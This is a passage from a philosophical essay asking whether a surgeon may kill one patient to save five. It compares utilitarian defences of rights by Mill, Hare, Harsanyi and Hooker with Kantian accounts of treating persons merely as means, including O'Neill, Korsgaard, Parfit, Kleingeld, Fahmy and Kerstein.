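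Mill defined having a right as having something "which society ought to defend me in the possession of", whether by law or by public opinion. The only reason he could give for why society ought to do so was general utility, though he thought the utility involved was of an unusual kind. People can forgo most goods or replace them with others, but nobody can do without security, because nothing beyond the pleasure of the moment is worth much if anyone stronger can take it away tomorrow. Mill thought this interest was so vital, and that people counted so firmly on others to share it, that its difference in degree from ordinary interests became a difference in kind. Jonathan Riley, a Mill scholar, explains that this security comes from a network of rights and duties assigned by laws, customs and consciences. Patients would not be secure if a surgeon spared them only when a calculation happened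 to favour it.

Mill also gave a reason for society to forbid harm more strictly than it requires rescue. He wrote that a person might not need other people's help but always needs them not to hurt him. The five patients badly need help, but the argument concerns the rules a whole society should enforce. Over a lifetime, nearly everyone gains more from the rule against killing than from a rule that would let surgeons kill to rescue others.

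Mill even discussed the principle at issue in the surgeon's dilemma. Some people think it unjust to punish a criminal as an example to others, and Mill said that they rely on the acknowledged injustice of making someone a sacrifice, "without his consent, for other people's benefit". He accepted this as a true rule of justice. But those who defend punishment as self-defence appeal to another true rule, and the followers of the reformer Robert Owen, who opposed all punishment because criminals do not make their own characters, appeal to a third. Each argument succeeds if we ignore the other rules, and Mill concluded that only utility can decide between them. That conclusion is too quick, because a deontologist can weigh conflicting principles of justice directly against each other, much as judges weigh one right against another without asking which ruling would produce the most happiness.

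Even so, Mill's account does well on the checklist of scope, direction and grip. Everyone needs security, so everyone has the right. The surgeon who operates wrongs the young man in particular, because he is the one with a claim to protection. The right also holds against ordinary benefits, but it is less clear that it holds against saving five lives, since the five have as vital an interest in staying alive as he has. To explain why the surgeon should not make that comparison at all, a utilitarian needs a theory of how people should decide.

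### What makes an act right and how to decide

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), by Brad Hooker, separates what makes acts wrong from how people should make decisions and when they deserve blame. Act-consequentialists call an act wrong whenever the person could have done something with better results, but they need not want people to compare the alternatives every time they act.

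Hooker gives four reasons why such calculation would backfire. People often don't know what the consequences of their acts will be. Finding out can take more time and effort than the decision justifies. Even when they have the facts, people miscalculate, especially when they are in a hurry or have something to gain. The fourth reason is what he calls expectation effects. If everyone knew that everyone else was calculating, each person might fear that others would lie, steal or commit assault whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best.

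Philosophers disagree about the fourth reason. The economist John Harsanyi thought that trust would break down in a society where everyone chose each act by calculating its effect on welfare, while Peter Singer and David Lewis thought it would not. Whoever is right about promises and everyday honesty, Harsanyi's fear seems justified in hospitals, where patients would be risking their lives.

Even act-consequentialists therefore usually recommend following rules such as "don't harm innocent others", because accepting those rules produces better results than trying to calculate the consequences of each act. They disagree with rule-consequentialists about what makes an act wrong. If breaking the rule would in fact do more good on some occasion, an act-consequentialist thinks breaking it is right, even though following the rule was a sensible way to decide. A rule-consequentialist thinks breaking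 it is wrong, because the best rules forbid it.

### Hare's two levels

R. M. Hare developed the act-utilitarian version most fully. In *Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism* (1976), he started from the meaning of moral words. Someone who says he ought to treat you in a certain way is prescribing that treatment for every situation exactly like this one, including the one in which he is in your position. If he takes this seriously, he has to give the preferences of everyone his action affects the same weight as his own. Hare thought this leads to maximising total benefit, and he called the result a Kantian or Christian variety of utilitarianism.

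Hare then asked how a perfectly informed act-utilitarian, whom he called an archangel, would bring up ordinary children. The archangel would implant good general principles that they could not break "without the greatest repugnance" and would be indignant to see others break. He would not teach them to calculate on every occasion, because they would lack the time and the information and would deceive themselves in their own favour. He would also teach them, as far as they were able, to think as he does when principles conflict, when a case is so unusual that the principles may not fit it, and above all when choosing which principles to teach the next generation. Hare later called thinking by such principles *intuitive* and the archangel's kind of thinking *critical*.

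People choosing principles should weight each case by how likely it is to arise. A principle that works well in ordinary hospitals is a good one even if it works badly in a hospital imagined by a philosopher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains why the best principles tend to be simple by distinguishing *observance utility*, the good that comes from actually following a principle, from *acceptance utility*, roughly the good that comes from people intending to follow it. A principle that permits adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway might do more good than a flat ban if people applied it accurately. But would-be seducers easily convince themselves that a marriage is finished, so the flat ban may well have the higher acceptance utility. Baron (2023), in *Richard M. Hare*, makes a similar point about torture. Whether torturing an informant would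 do more good depends on how likely he is to reveal something nobody could learn another way, how many lives this would save and how lasting the harm would be. People estimating these things under pressure are prone to self-serving errors, so someone who feels that torture is never justified may do better to trust that feeling.

Hare used the two levels to explain consent in a reply to J. L. Mackie in Frey's collection *Utility and Rights* (1984). Tom intensely desires Ann, who has only a slight preference not to indulge him just now. Tom would get his way if the stronger desire won, yet everyone agrees that Ann has a right to refuse and that the law should protect her. Hare admitted that this right shows more concern for Ann than for Tom. He argued that critical thinking, which requires equal concern for everyone, still supports it, because a general principle protecting people's bodies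 from unwanted interference serves everyone's interests best, even though applying it sometimes frustrates the stronger desire. On this account, the surgeon should not weigh the young man's wish to keep his organs against the wishes of the five, because she should follow a principle that makes his refusal decisive.

### Rule utilitarianism

Harsanyi went further and defined a right act as one that conforms to the correct moral rule for the situation. The correct rule is the one that would yield the most expected social utility if all morally motivated people followed it in similar situations. George Berkeley expressed the same idea in 1712, before utilitarianism had its name, when he wrote that the good of mankind should guide the framing of moral rules, but that people should be guided in their conduct by the rules themselves.

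Hooker refines the formula by framing it in terms of acceptance. An act is wrong, roughly, if it is forbidden by the code of rules whose acceptance has the greatest expected good. To find a code's expected good, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. If two codes tie, the one closer to conventional morality wins, since large changes in morality tend to have unexpected and usually bad consequences. The consequences that count include the effects of the acts the code leads to and other effects of people accepting it, such as the reassurance it gives them.

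They also include the burden of teaching the code to a new generation. Hooker compares a simple code whose acceptance would be worth *n* with a more complicated one worth *n* + 5. If the burden of teaching is 1 for the simple code and 7 for the complicated one, their net values are *n* − 1 and *n* − 2, so the simple code is better. A complicated code might contain many fine exceptions to the rule against operating without consent, and each would have to do enough good to outweigh the burden of teaching it. Hooker ignores the difficulty of persuading people to give up their present rules, because otherwise a sexist or racist society could justify its prejudices by pointing out how hard it would be to abandon them.

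This brings rule utilitarians closest to ordinary constraints. They can say that the operation is *wrong*, whereas Hare can say only that a good surgeon would refuse and that refusing is almost certainly right.

### When overriding consent would pay

Suppose that a government is considering a rule that lets officials override consent when they judge that killing one person will save five. Let *p* be the proportion of overrides in which they judge correctly. When they are right, one person dies and five live, a net gain of four lives. When they are wrong, the transplants fail and one person has died for nothing. Each override also costs *t* lives in lost trust, because frightened people stay away from hospitals. The expected gain from each override is

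4*p* − (1 − *p*) − *t* = 5*p* − 1 − *t*

lives, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than (1 + *t*)/5.

| Lives lost to distrust per override (*t*) | Share of overrides that must succeed (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 20% |
| 1 | More than 40% |
| 2 | More than 60% |
| 3 | More than 80% |
| 4 | Overriding never pays |

If the government ignored trust, it would have to tolerate any failure rate below 80%. At a success rate of exactly 20%, five overrides would kill five unwilling people and save five others, so any higher rate would count as an improvement. As *t* rises, the officials have to be more accurate, and when it reaches four lives per override, even perfect accuracy isn't enough.

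The officials are also likely to overestimate *p*. Suppose that killing one person would save five others in only 10 of every 1,000 cases, and that the officials classify 90% of cases correctly. They would approve 9 of the 10 genuine cases and 99 of the other 990, so only 9 of the 108 overrides, or about 8%, would succeed. The rule would then lead to more deaths than it prevented, even if it frightened nobody and even though each official was right 90% of the time.

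The government might respond by allowing overrides only in the clearest cases, which would raise *p*. But this could also raise *t*, because the rule's existence may keep patients away however rarely officials use it. If ten people a year die because the rule exists and officials use it twice, each override accounts for five deaths, and no degree of accuracy will make up for that. A flat ban can therefore do better than a policy of rare and careful exceptions, which people tend to see as the sensible compromise. Defenders of consent rules in medical research similarly appeal to the trust of volunteers.

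With other numbers, though, the same formula supports the exception. If officials were right 95% of the time and each override led to only one death through lost trust, each would save 2.75 lives on average. The loss of trust could also shrink as attitudes changed. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023), in *The Rights Objection*, point out that if the six people did not know which of them was healthy, they would all want the surgeon to operate, because each would then have a five in six chance of surviving instead of one in six. People who came to see a rule allowing this as a kind of insurance might not fear it. The utilitarian constraint on our hospitals would then lapse, though the young man would have refused just as firmly. In the formula, his refusal matters only through its effects on other people's trust.

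Dependence on facts is not in itself a defect. Most beliefs about how to treat people depend on facts, and a deontologist also needs facts to know whether a patient understood what he agreed to. A utilitarian can add that the relevant facts are stable, since human beings have always feared violence and have always judged badly when their own interests were at stake. That gives her a constraint firm enough for any known society. But someone who believes that the young man's status alone forbids the operation will think that the prohibition should not depend on facts about other people's fears.

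### Rule worship and collapse

J. J. C. Smart, an act utilitarian, named the best-known objection to rule utilitarianism "rule worship". If a rule's only purpose is to promote welfare, it seems irrational to follow it when breaking it is known to be better. A rule utilitarian could allow an exception for such cases, but then she would have to allow one whenever breaking the rule does more good. Her rule would then forbid surgeons to operate without consent except when doing so produces more welfare, which requires the case-by-case calculation she wanted to avoid. Philosophers call this the collapse of rule utilitarianism into act utilitarianism.

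Harsanyi's *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* answers Richard Brandt and David Lyons, who had argued that rule utilitarianism is equivalent to act utilitarianism, by using a decision-theoretical model to show that the two differ. The rules people accept affect what they expect of one another and what it is in their interest to do. If promises were binding only when keeping them did the most good, people could rely on them much less. Similarly, if surgeons followed the rule with the built-in exception, healthy people would expect to be at risk in hospitals and would have reason to keep their tissue types secret. The flat rule does not have these effects, so the two rules have different consequences even when no surgeon faces the choice. The best rule may therefore leave out some exceptions that would do good if made once in secret.

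This reply is convincing, but it makes the charge of rule worship harder to answer. Because the best code contains a flat ban, a surgeon who follows it will sometimes let five people die when operating would have done more good without damaging anyone's trust. Rajczi's *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* quotes Eric Wiland's complaint that a theory seems "rather arbitrary", and almost incoherent, if it picks rules for the good they do but does not judge acts the same way.

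Hooker answers in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) that a rule-consequentialist need not begin with an overriding commitment to maximise the good. He defends the theory because it fits our considered moral convictions better than its rivals do and explains what those convictions have in common. Someone who accepts it for that reason can consistently keep a rule even when breaking it would produce more welfare. This removes the incoherence, but it also weakens the derivation of the constraint from the theory. The conviction that the surgeon may not operate is now part of the evidence for the theory, so Hooker can use the theory to explain the conviction but not to give it independent support.

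Hare keeps the commitment to maximising, so he has to answer differently. He denies that the surgeon has the knowledge attributed to her in the objection. For him, an act is *rational* if it is the one most likely to be right on the available evidence, and refusing to operate is rational even if operating would, by a fluke, have been right. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell strengthen this reply with what they call higher-order evidence. A surgeon whose reasoning seems to show that murder would be for the best should consider how often people who reached that conclusion were mistaken. Philosophers can stipulate that the surgeon is certain and correct, but whether our reactions to such cases prove anything is a separate question.

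Even if she does know, Hare thought, a good person might be unable to bring herself to break the principle, and she would then be doing the wrong thing from the best of motives. He did not think that educators should try to prevent this, because any clause added to the principle to make her act correctly in the rare case would lead her, or others, to act wrongly in more common ones. That seems a reasonable view of how to bring people up, but it concedes that a surgeon who let the five die out of respect for the young man's refusal would be making a mistake.

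Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could live with both levels of thinking at once. He argued that someone horrified by the operation can't keep seeing it as horrible while also believing that maximum satisfaction is all that matters and that her horror is a device for achieving it. Hare replied that a military commander can think about tactics, the overall aim of victory and the principles of war at the same time. But the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Hare points out that a commander's principles are rules of thumb, which he can drop without regret when they stop serving his aim. Hare wanted moral principles to have a much stronger hold, so that people would feel compunction even when breaking them was justified.

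Williams perhaps exaggerated the difficulty. Parents know there is an evolutionary explanation for their devotion to their children, and they are no less devoted. But that knowledge concerns where a feeling comes from. Hare's surgeon knows that under some conditions her horror would be unjustified, which is more disturbing. She can keep it only by not thinking too hard, while she is in the hospital, about whether those conditions hold that day.

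### What the slave complains about

Even if Hare's and the rule utilitarians' versions of the derivation matched common moral opinion in every case, they would still face the objection that they seem to give the wrong reason. In the introduction to *Utility and Rights*, Frey describes this worry about killing. If a classical utilitarian explains why murder is wrong by its effects on other people, she leaves out the victim. She can add that his death removes his future pleasure from the world, but then a new person with equally pleasant experiences could make up the loss. Most of us think that a murder does something to the victim that no replacement can put right.

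Slavery raises the problem in a sharper form. Hare had experienced forced labour himself, as a prisoner of war put to work by the Japanese on the Burma railway. In a passage from his article "What Is Wrong with Slavery" (1979), quoted in the online discussion *Slavery and Utilitarianism* (2013), he insisted that a utilitarian can't know that slavery is wrong without looking at the facts, and has to show from history and observation that it produces misery. He thought it an advantage of his theory that it was "exposed to the facts".

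Hare imagined two neighbouring islands. On Juba, the authorities have kept slavery but abolished cruel punishments, and the slaves live fairly well. On Camaica, everyone is free but very poor, and people regularly try to get into Juba as slaves. If Juba existed, a utilitarian might have to approve of its institutions. Hare answered that human nature makes such a place extremely unlikely. Masters with that much power would not go on treating slaves humanely, and the system would gradually corrupt their moral sense until any advantages had disappeared.

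He was surely right about the history, and the argument gives a utilitarian good reason to oppose every system of slavery that has ever existed. But a slave's own complaint may be a different one. Suppose that a slave on Juba asks his owner what gives him the right to decide where he lives and whom he works for. The owner shows him, with accurate accounts, that the island's total welfare would fall if the slave were freed. That does not seem to answer the slave's question. The slave would also have made his case badly by saying that masters in general are likely to become cruel.

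Hare's treatment of the fanatic has the same weakness. He accepted that on his theory a Nazi whose desire to be rid of Jews outweighed all the suffering involved ought to get his way, and replied that no actual Nazi ever had such intense desires. That is true, but the victims' objection did not depend on how intense the Nazis' desires were. H. J. McCloskey, another contributor to Frey's collection, concludes more generally that utilitarians can recommend giving people rights but have to deny that anyone has rights simply as a person.

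The objection is sometimes unfair to utilitarians. They don't have to rely on remote effects to condemn slavery, since on their account the main thing wrong with it is what it does to the slaves. A slave who protests at beatings, hunger or the sale of his children is complaining about harms that a utilitarian counts. She can also count his desire not to be anyone's property, even if he is well fed, and she can use Mill's distinction between happiness and contentment to explain why a comfortable slave may still have a poor life. But she has to add all of this to a total that also includes the owner's gains.

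Mill anticipated the wider complaint. He conceded that people who resent an injustice are thinking about the individual case, not society at large. But someone whose resentment is moral, and not mere anger at having suffered, feels that he is asserting a rule that benefits others as well as himself. Mill thought that even Kant tacitly admitted this, because a principle could be fit for all rational beings to adopt only if it served their collective interest. A modern utilitarian can put the reply in terms of Hare's two levels. At the intuitive level, the slave asserts his right and means exactly what he says. Critical thinking explains why people should recognise such a right, and the slave doesn't need to have that explanation in mind for it to be correct.

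The comparison works only if the explanation leaves the claim intact, as chemistry does with water. The slave says that his owner has no right to keep him *whatever others gain from it*. If his claim rests on the collective benefit of recognising it, it loses its support when the benefit disappears, and what he said was false. Ann likewise thinks that Tom may not touch her because she has refused, but Hare's account makes the authority of her refusal depend on how a general practice of respecting refusals works out for everyone, including people like Tom. The utilitarian has to regard their belief that these claims don't depend on collective benefit as a useful exaggeration.

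She may be willing to do so. She can reply that a right must have some basis, that protecting people's vital interests is the most intelligible one, and that saying it rests on the person's status only restates the claim more solemnly. This reply has some force against anyone who treats the word "dignity" as the end of the explanation. To answer it, a deontologist has to explain what wrong the owner does to his slave, and the surgeon to her patient, even when everything turns out for the best.

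## The ban on treating persons merely as means

On Kant's account, the slave owner and the surgeon act wrongly because each uses another person merely as a means. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant stated the prohibition in what philosophers call the Formula of Humanity, which requires each person to use humanity, in himself and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". By "humanity" Kant meant the rational nature of persons, roughly their capacity to set ends and to act on principles.

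### Kant's argument for the formula

Kant started by distinguishing two kinds of command. A hypothetical imperative applies only to people who want a certain thing, so anyone who stops wanting it can ignore the command. A categorical imperative binds people whatever they want. Kant thought that moral duties, if there are any, have to be categorical. If the only reason not to make lying promises were that people stop trusting liars they catch, the rule would be prudent advice, and a liar who was sure of not getting caught could ignore it.

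He then asked what could lie behind a command of this kind. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People always act for the sake of some end, so a command that binds every rational being needs an end that holds for every rational being.
2. The ends that people adopt because they desire something have worth only in relation to those desires, so they support only hypothetical imperatives.
3. If there is a categorical imperative, there must therefore be something whose existence has absolute worth. Kant called this an end in itself.
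4. The things people desire cannot be ends in themselves, because they would be worthless if nobody desired them. Nor can the desires, since any rational being would wish to be free of them. Beings without reason have worth only as means. That leaves rational beings.
5. Each human being necessarily thinks of his own existence as an end in itself, and every other rational being does so on the same rational ground.
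6. Rational nature is therefore an end in itself for everyone, and everyone must treat it as one.

Kant said that he had not yet shown that any categorical imperative exists. He called the claim about other rational beings in step 5 a postulate, and said he would give grounds for it in the last part of the book. An egoist will resist that step, since he may value his own existence only because it is his, which gives him no reason to value anyone else's. Kant has to answer that the egoist values himself *as a rational being*, so his reason for valuing himself applies to every other rational being.

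A utilitarian will object earlier, at step 4. She can accept that morality commands categorically, since she thinks everyone ought to promote welfare whether they want to or not, but she will deny that this step eliminates welfare. Kant's claim that rational beings would wish to have no desires is hard to believe, and he later wrote that natural inclinations are good in themselves and that wanting to root them out would be futile and harmful. But a Kantian does not need that claim. Satisfying a desire seems to matter because the person who has it matters, so the worth of welfare depends on the worth of persons. The utilitarian may well agree, and add that this is why she wants each person to have more welfare.

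Even if the argument succeeds, much depends on what sort of end a person is. Most ends are things people try to bring about, such as a finished house. Persons already exist, and Kant described their humanity as the "supreme limiting condition" on everyone's freedom of action. This is hard to reconcile with Cummiskey's view that people should promote rational nature as effectively as they can. But Kant also drew from the formula a positive duty to further the ends of others as far as possible, and he distinguished the two requirements in his examples. A man who borrows money on a false promise uses the lender merely as a means, as a surgeon who operated would use the patient. A man who refuses to help anyone in need uses nobody but fails to treat humanity as an end, as would a surgeon who let the five die out of indifference.

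### Price and dignity

A few pages later Kant contrasted dignity with the price of replaceable things. Skill and hard work have a market price. Wit and a lively imagination have an "affective" price because people take pleasure in them. Keeping promises and helping others on principle have dignity, an inner worth that does not depend on any advantage they produce. Kant thought anyone who brought dignity into "computation or comparison" with a price would attack its holiness.

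In this passage, Kant compared things that have dignity with things that have a price, not one bearer of dignity with five. He raised the moral way of thinking above all price and ascribed dignity to humanity "insofar as it is capable of morality". The passage therefore supports the claim that nobody may weigh one person against others less directly than people often suggest when they cite it. It clearly enough rules out killing a man to sell his organs, but to forbid killing him to save five others, a Kantian has to rely on the ban on mere use.

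In *Kant's Conception of Human Dignity*, Sensen (2009) argues that Kant's readers have also misunderstood the word "dignity". When Kant spoke of the dignity of a monarch, he meant that the monarch stands above his subjects. The dignity of humanity similarly means that human beings stand above the rest of nature because they are free. On this reading dignity is an elevated position and cannot be the basis for respect. In *Dignity, Law and Value*, Baiasu summarises the claim in Sensen's *Kant on Human Dignity* (2011): people have dignity because others should respect them, not the other way round.

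Sensen's argument comes from Kant's theory of autonomy, which holds that only laws given by a person's own reason can bind her morally. If the duty of respect depended on a value, people would first have to detect that value. The senses do not detect values, and feelings vary from person to person, so neither could support a law for everyone. Sensen concludes that reason commands respect directly, and that this command determines what is valuable.

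The *Groundwork* supports both sides. Kant wrote that nothing has any worth except what the law determines for it, which favours Sensen. But he also wrote that a categorical imperative would need its ground in something of absolute worth, and step 3 depends on this. Baiasu tries to reconcile the two by distinguishing kinds of priority. Kant held that the moral law could not exist without freedom, though people learn they are free only through the law. Perhaps a value can likewise exist before the law, even if only the law gives it authority. Shell, in *Kant’s “Idea” of Dignity*, sees no need to choose, since she thinks Kantian dignity is both elevation and unconditional worth. Sensen, in *Kant on Human Dignity reconsidered*, still denies that the duty of respect rests on a value, but he grants that people have often used the older idea of dignity, meaning elevation, as a plausible but incomplete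 shorthand argument for respecting others.

This dispute affects Cummiskey's argument, which needs rational nature to have value before there are any duties, because that value is what he wants people to promote. If Sensen is right, the duty of respect comes first and there is no prior value to maximise. But Sensen's reading also leaves Kant with less to say to someone who asks why she should respect the young man. Kant can reply that reason commands it, but according to Baiasu, Sensen regards his book as preparing the justification of that command rather than completing it.

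### Using people and merely using them

People use each other all the time. Customers use waiters to get dinner, waiters use customers to earn tips, and nobody objects. *Treating Persons as Means*, Samuel Kerstein's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from such cases. Kant's ban must therefore depend on the word "merely", which has proved very hard to explain.

Kerstein defines using a person as intentionally doing something to or with them to achieve an end, while intending that their presence or participation contribute to that end. On this definition, an usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child on a balcony does not use the spectator, who was only in the way. A pilot who bombs enemy soldiers does not use the bystanders he expects to kill. He may still be acting wrongly, but a Kantian would have to object on other grounds. The definition also distinguishes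 Thomson's trolley driver, who does not need the workman to be on the side track, from the surgeon, who needs the young man's body.

Read literally, "merely" would mean "only". The British philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that we treat someone merely as a means if we use him and also regard him as a tool, ignoring his well-being and moral claims. This fits the everyday complaint "you're just using me", but it concerns attitudes more than acts. Parfit imagined a gangster who regards a barista as a tool for getting coffee and would do anything to her that suited him, but who does nothing wrong when he pays for his coffee. Conversely, Kant's borrower might have told the truth if the lie would have bankrupted the lender. If so, he does not regard the lender as a mere tool, yet Kant thought that he uses the lender merely as a means.

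Most Kantians therefore look at what the person could agree to. They start from Kant's remark that the lender cannot possibly agree to the way the borrower treats him, and so cannot "contain in himself the end of this action". Philosophers have drawn several tests from this sentence, and they come apart in three cases:

- *The lying promise.* A man borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he never will.
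- *The surgeon.* She cuts up the young man, who has refused, and saves five patients with his organs.
- *The shield.* A gunman across a square takes aim at a woman. She steps behind a passer-by who is wearing headphones and has noticed nothing, and the bullet kills him.

All three look like plain examples of wrongful use, so a good test should condemn them all.

### Could the person refuse, or share the end?

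The British philosopher Onora O'Neill asks whether the other person *could* consent, which she thinks is possible only if he can avert or change the action by refusing. The lender cannot refuse the borrower's scheme because he does not know about it. The young man refuses, but the surgeon operates anyway. The passer-by has no chance to refuse. On O'Neill's test, all three agents use someone merely as a means.

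Many people who do nothing wrong also fail the test. Fahmy (2022), in *Never Merely as a Means*, reviews the standard counterexamples. A jogger who has collapsed in a park cannot refuse resuscitation, and a suspect cannot avert an arrest by refusing to take part. Kerstein adds a man who has to lie to his sister-in-law to keep his wife's birthday party a surprise. Read literally, the test can also be too lenient. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, Kerstein points out that a victim who persuades a mugger to take only half of the victim's money has changed the action by withholding agreement. The mugging would then pass the test, though O'Neill would certainly still call it coercion.

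Christine Korsgaard asks whether the person being used could share the agent's end, or whether the act prevents him from choosing whether to contribute to it. This explains the lying promise very well, because the lie hides the borrower's real end. If the lender saw through it, he could only pretend to accept the promise.

The surgeon's case is more difficult. A heroic volunteer could agree to give up his organs, so consent to the operation is possible. Pauline Kleingeld's *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020) concludes that Korsgaard's test therefore does not rule out the surgeon's operation, although Kant condemned even taking a tooth from one person to plant in another's mouth. One could reply that operating on a man who has refused is a different action from operating on a volunteer, and that nobody can consent to an operation against his will. But this reply relies on the man's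 actual refusal, so it no longer matters what he *could* have agreed to.

It is also unclear what Korsgaard's test implies about the shield. The passer-by has no choice about whether to save the woman, but the reason is his headphones, not anything she did. The test can also give strange results when an agent does take care to stay hidden. Kerstein imagines young men lost on a mountain who secretly follow an experienced hiker down because they are too embarrassed to ask for help. They prevent him from choosing whether to guide them, but it seems harsh to say that they wrong him.

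Another version of the test uses Kant's principle that whoever wills an end must will the necessary means or give up the end. A person cannot share an agent's end if pursuing it would defeat some end of his own that he is unwilling to give up. The lender wants his money back, the young man has plans for his life, and the passer-by wants to get home, so none of them can share the agent's end. The jogger presumably shares the rescuer's end, so the rescuer passes the test. But the test gives the wrong result in competitions. A tennis player determined to be the year's top player cannot share her opponent's end of becoming the top player, yet an opponent who beats her fairly does her no wrong.

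Kerstein suggests that some deceptions may seem innocent because the deceived person could share the end, even though she had no chance to refuse. The sister-in-law would want the party to be a surprise. One could therefore condemn a use only when the person can neither refuse it nor share its end. This test clears the rescuer, the lost hikers and the husband, and it still condemns the borrower, the surgeon and the woman behind the passer-by. But it also clears a fundraiser who lies to a generous man to get money for a charity he would gladly have supported, and it condemns police officers for making arrests, because a suspect can neither stop his arrest nor share the end of putting him in prison.

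### Would it be rational to agree?

Parfit read Kant's remark about the lender as a principle that it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they could not *rationally* consent. To apply it, we suppose the person knows the relevant facts and has the power to decide, and ask whether he would have sufficient reason to agree. Parfit thought that people have reasons to care about everyone's good as well as special reasons to care about themselves and those close to them. When these reasons conflict, people often have sufficient reason to choose either way. Someone who must choose between avoiding an injury to himself and saving a distant stranger's life could rationally do either.

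The young man would therefore have sufficient reason to refuse the operation, but arguably also to accept it, because his death would save five people. If so, the surgeon may operate even while the young man begs for his life. The woman in the square has a weaker case than the surgeon, though she kills nobody herself, because the passer-by's death saves only one person. It does not make the outcome better overall, so he has no sufficient reason to agree to it. If two people had been sheltering behind him, he might have had sufficient reason. Similarly, the borrower may lie if he needs the money badly enough, for instance to pay for an operation that will save his child.

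Parfit thought that a similar result, about pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, was a reason to reject Kant's principle. Kleingeld replies that the principle is not Kant's, since Kant never allowed anyone to kill or steal because the victim could rationally have agreed. The test also seems to misunderstand the purpose of consent. A woman may have sufficient reason to give her savings to famine relief, but this does not permit a charity to empty her account.

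### Did the person agree, and did it matter to the agent?

The simplest alternative is to ask whether the person actually agreed. The young man refused, the passer-by agreed to nothing, and the lender agreed to a loan that the borrower did not intend to repay. If consent obtained by deceit does not count, all three cases fail the test.

Kleingeld argues that a person's actual consent is not enough to rule out using them merely as a means. She imagines a genocidal dictator who selects members of the targeted group for dangerous medical experiments that would benefit the rest of humanity. One of the victims, a radical utilitarian, happens to approve. It would be odd to say that the dictator uses every victim except him merely as a means, since she would have experimented on him even if he had protested.

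Kleingeld therefore moves the requirement into the agent's reasoning. On her account, an agent uses someone merely as a means if and only if she uses him for her ends without making this use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on his genuine consent. The dictator uses every victim merely as a means, and would do so even if she chose only volunteers because it amused her. The borrower, the surgeon and the woman in the square also use others merely as means. Kleingeld notes that her account matches the usual understanding of informed consent in medical research, which makes consent the researcher's responsibility.

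Kleingeld addresses the case of the jogger by pointing out that Kant wrote of "using" people, which two influential English translators translated as "treating" them. In her view, a benevolent rescuer uses resuscitation to save the jogger but does not use the jogger. A man who resuscitates strangers solely to become famous does use the jogger merely as a means. His act is still permissible, much as Kant's shopkeeper does the right thing when he charges children fair prices out of self-interest.

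If someone can act permissibly while using a person merely as a means, then showing that the surgeon uses the young man in this way does not show that she may not operate. Kleingeld's account suggests an answer to this problem. A rescuer who always made his use of people depend on their consent would still resuscitate the jogger, but a surgeon who did so would not operate once the young man refused.

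Fahmy finds Kleingeld's treatment of the jogger unconvincing, because the rescuer plainly needs the jogger to be there. She also describes a thief who takes a shopping bag from an unlocked car without thinking about its owner. Kant held that people who attack the property of others use them merely as means. But on Kleingeld's definition the thief does not use the owner at all, because the owner plays no part in the thief's reasoning.

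An example from G. A. Cohen is more troubling because it is so trivial. Someone positions herself so that another person, who has not agreed to it, keeps the light out of her eyes. It is hard to see what he could complain about, but like the woman in the square, she stands behind a stranger and uses his body to block something. Kleingeld leaves open whether consent must always be explicit, so she could say that people in public places implicitly agree to cast shade but not to stop bullets. That is surely true, but only because a bullet would kill him and he has a claim that others not expose him to one, so consent does not explain the difference.

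The table collects the verdicts. "Yes" means that, on the test, the agent uses the person merely as a means.

| Test for mere use | Lying promise | Surgeon | Shield | Doubtful verdict elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He could not avert the use by refusing (O'Neill) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Condemns the jogger's rescuer |
| The act prevents him from choosing whether to contribute (Korsgaard) | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Condemns the lost hikers |
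| The agent's end would defeat an end he will not give up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Condemns fair competitors |
| He could neither refuse nor share the end | Yes | Yes | Yes | Clears the lying fundraiser |
| He would lack sufficient reason to agree (Parfit) | Usually | No | Yes, if it saves only one | Lets large benefits replace consent |
| He did not actually agree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Clears the dictator with one victim |
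| The agent did not make the use depend on his consent (Kleingeld) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Condemns the person seeking shade |

### Whether the ban needs other duties

Fahmy concludes that nobody can identify mere use without already knowing some of our duties. On her account, an agent uses someone merely as a means if and only if she uses him as a means and in doing so violates a duty that she owes him. His consent can release her from some of these duties, as when he lends her his car or agrees to an operation, but not from others. Fahmy thinks that consent cannot remove the duty not to kill people for one's own purposes, because on Kant's view persons may not destroy their own capacity for morality for such purposes either. She allows for exceptions, and Kant himself left open whether a man bitten by a rabid dog was wrong to kill himself before madness made him dangerous. But the surgeon would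 apparently wrong even a willing donor, and anyone who bases dignity on free choice will find that hard to accept.

Fahmy's account easily distinguishes the two women, since the one who wants shade violates no duty and the one in the square presumably does. But the ban on mere use then only classifies wrongs we have already recognised, and doesn't help us work out which acts are wrong. A utilitarian who explained unfelt wrongs as humiliation faced a similar difficulty, because she needed a prior judgment that someone had done wrong. Fahmy avoids this circularity by deriving duties from the positive half of the formula, the command to treat humanity always as an end, and asking whether an act would damage a person's moral capacity or deny his equal standing. Allen Wood, another leading Kantian, had gone further, holding that people make "far too much" of the ban and that no concrete duty follows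 from it. Kleingeld objects that Kant divided his examples by whether they violate the ban, and that this division makes no sense if the ban has no function.

Kerstein tries to keep the ban informative. In *How to Treat Persons* (2013), he looks for sufficient conditions for mere use and states them, as far as possible, without moral terms, so that we can apply them before deciding what is right. He also gives up Kant's claim that the ban is absolute. He holds that mere use is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always a strong moral reason against it, but other reasons can outweigh it. This helps with cases that are difficult for almost every test of mere use. The victim of two muggers may permissibly push one into the other to escape, although he uses the man he pushes without giving him any chance to refuse. Some philosophers also think it permissible to use one person to save a million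 from a nuclear attack.

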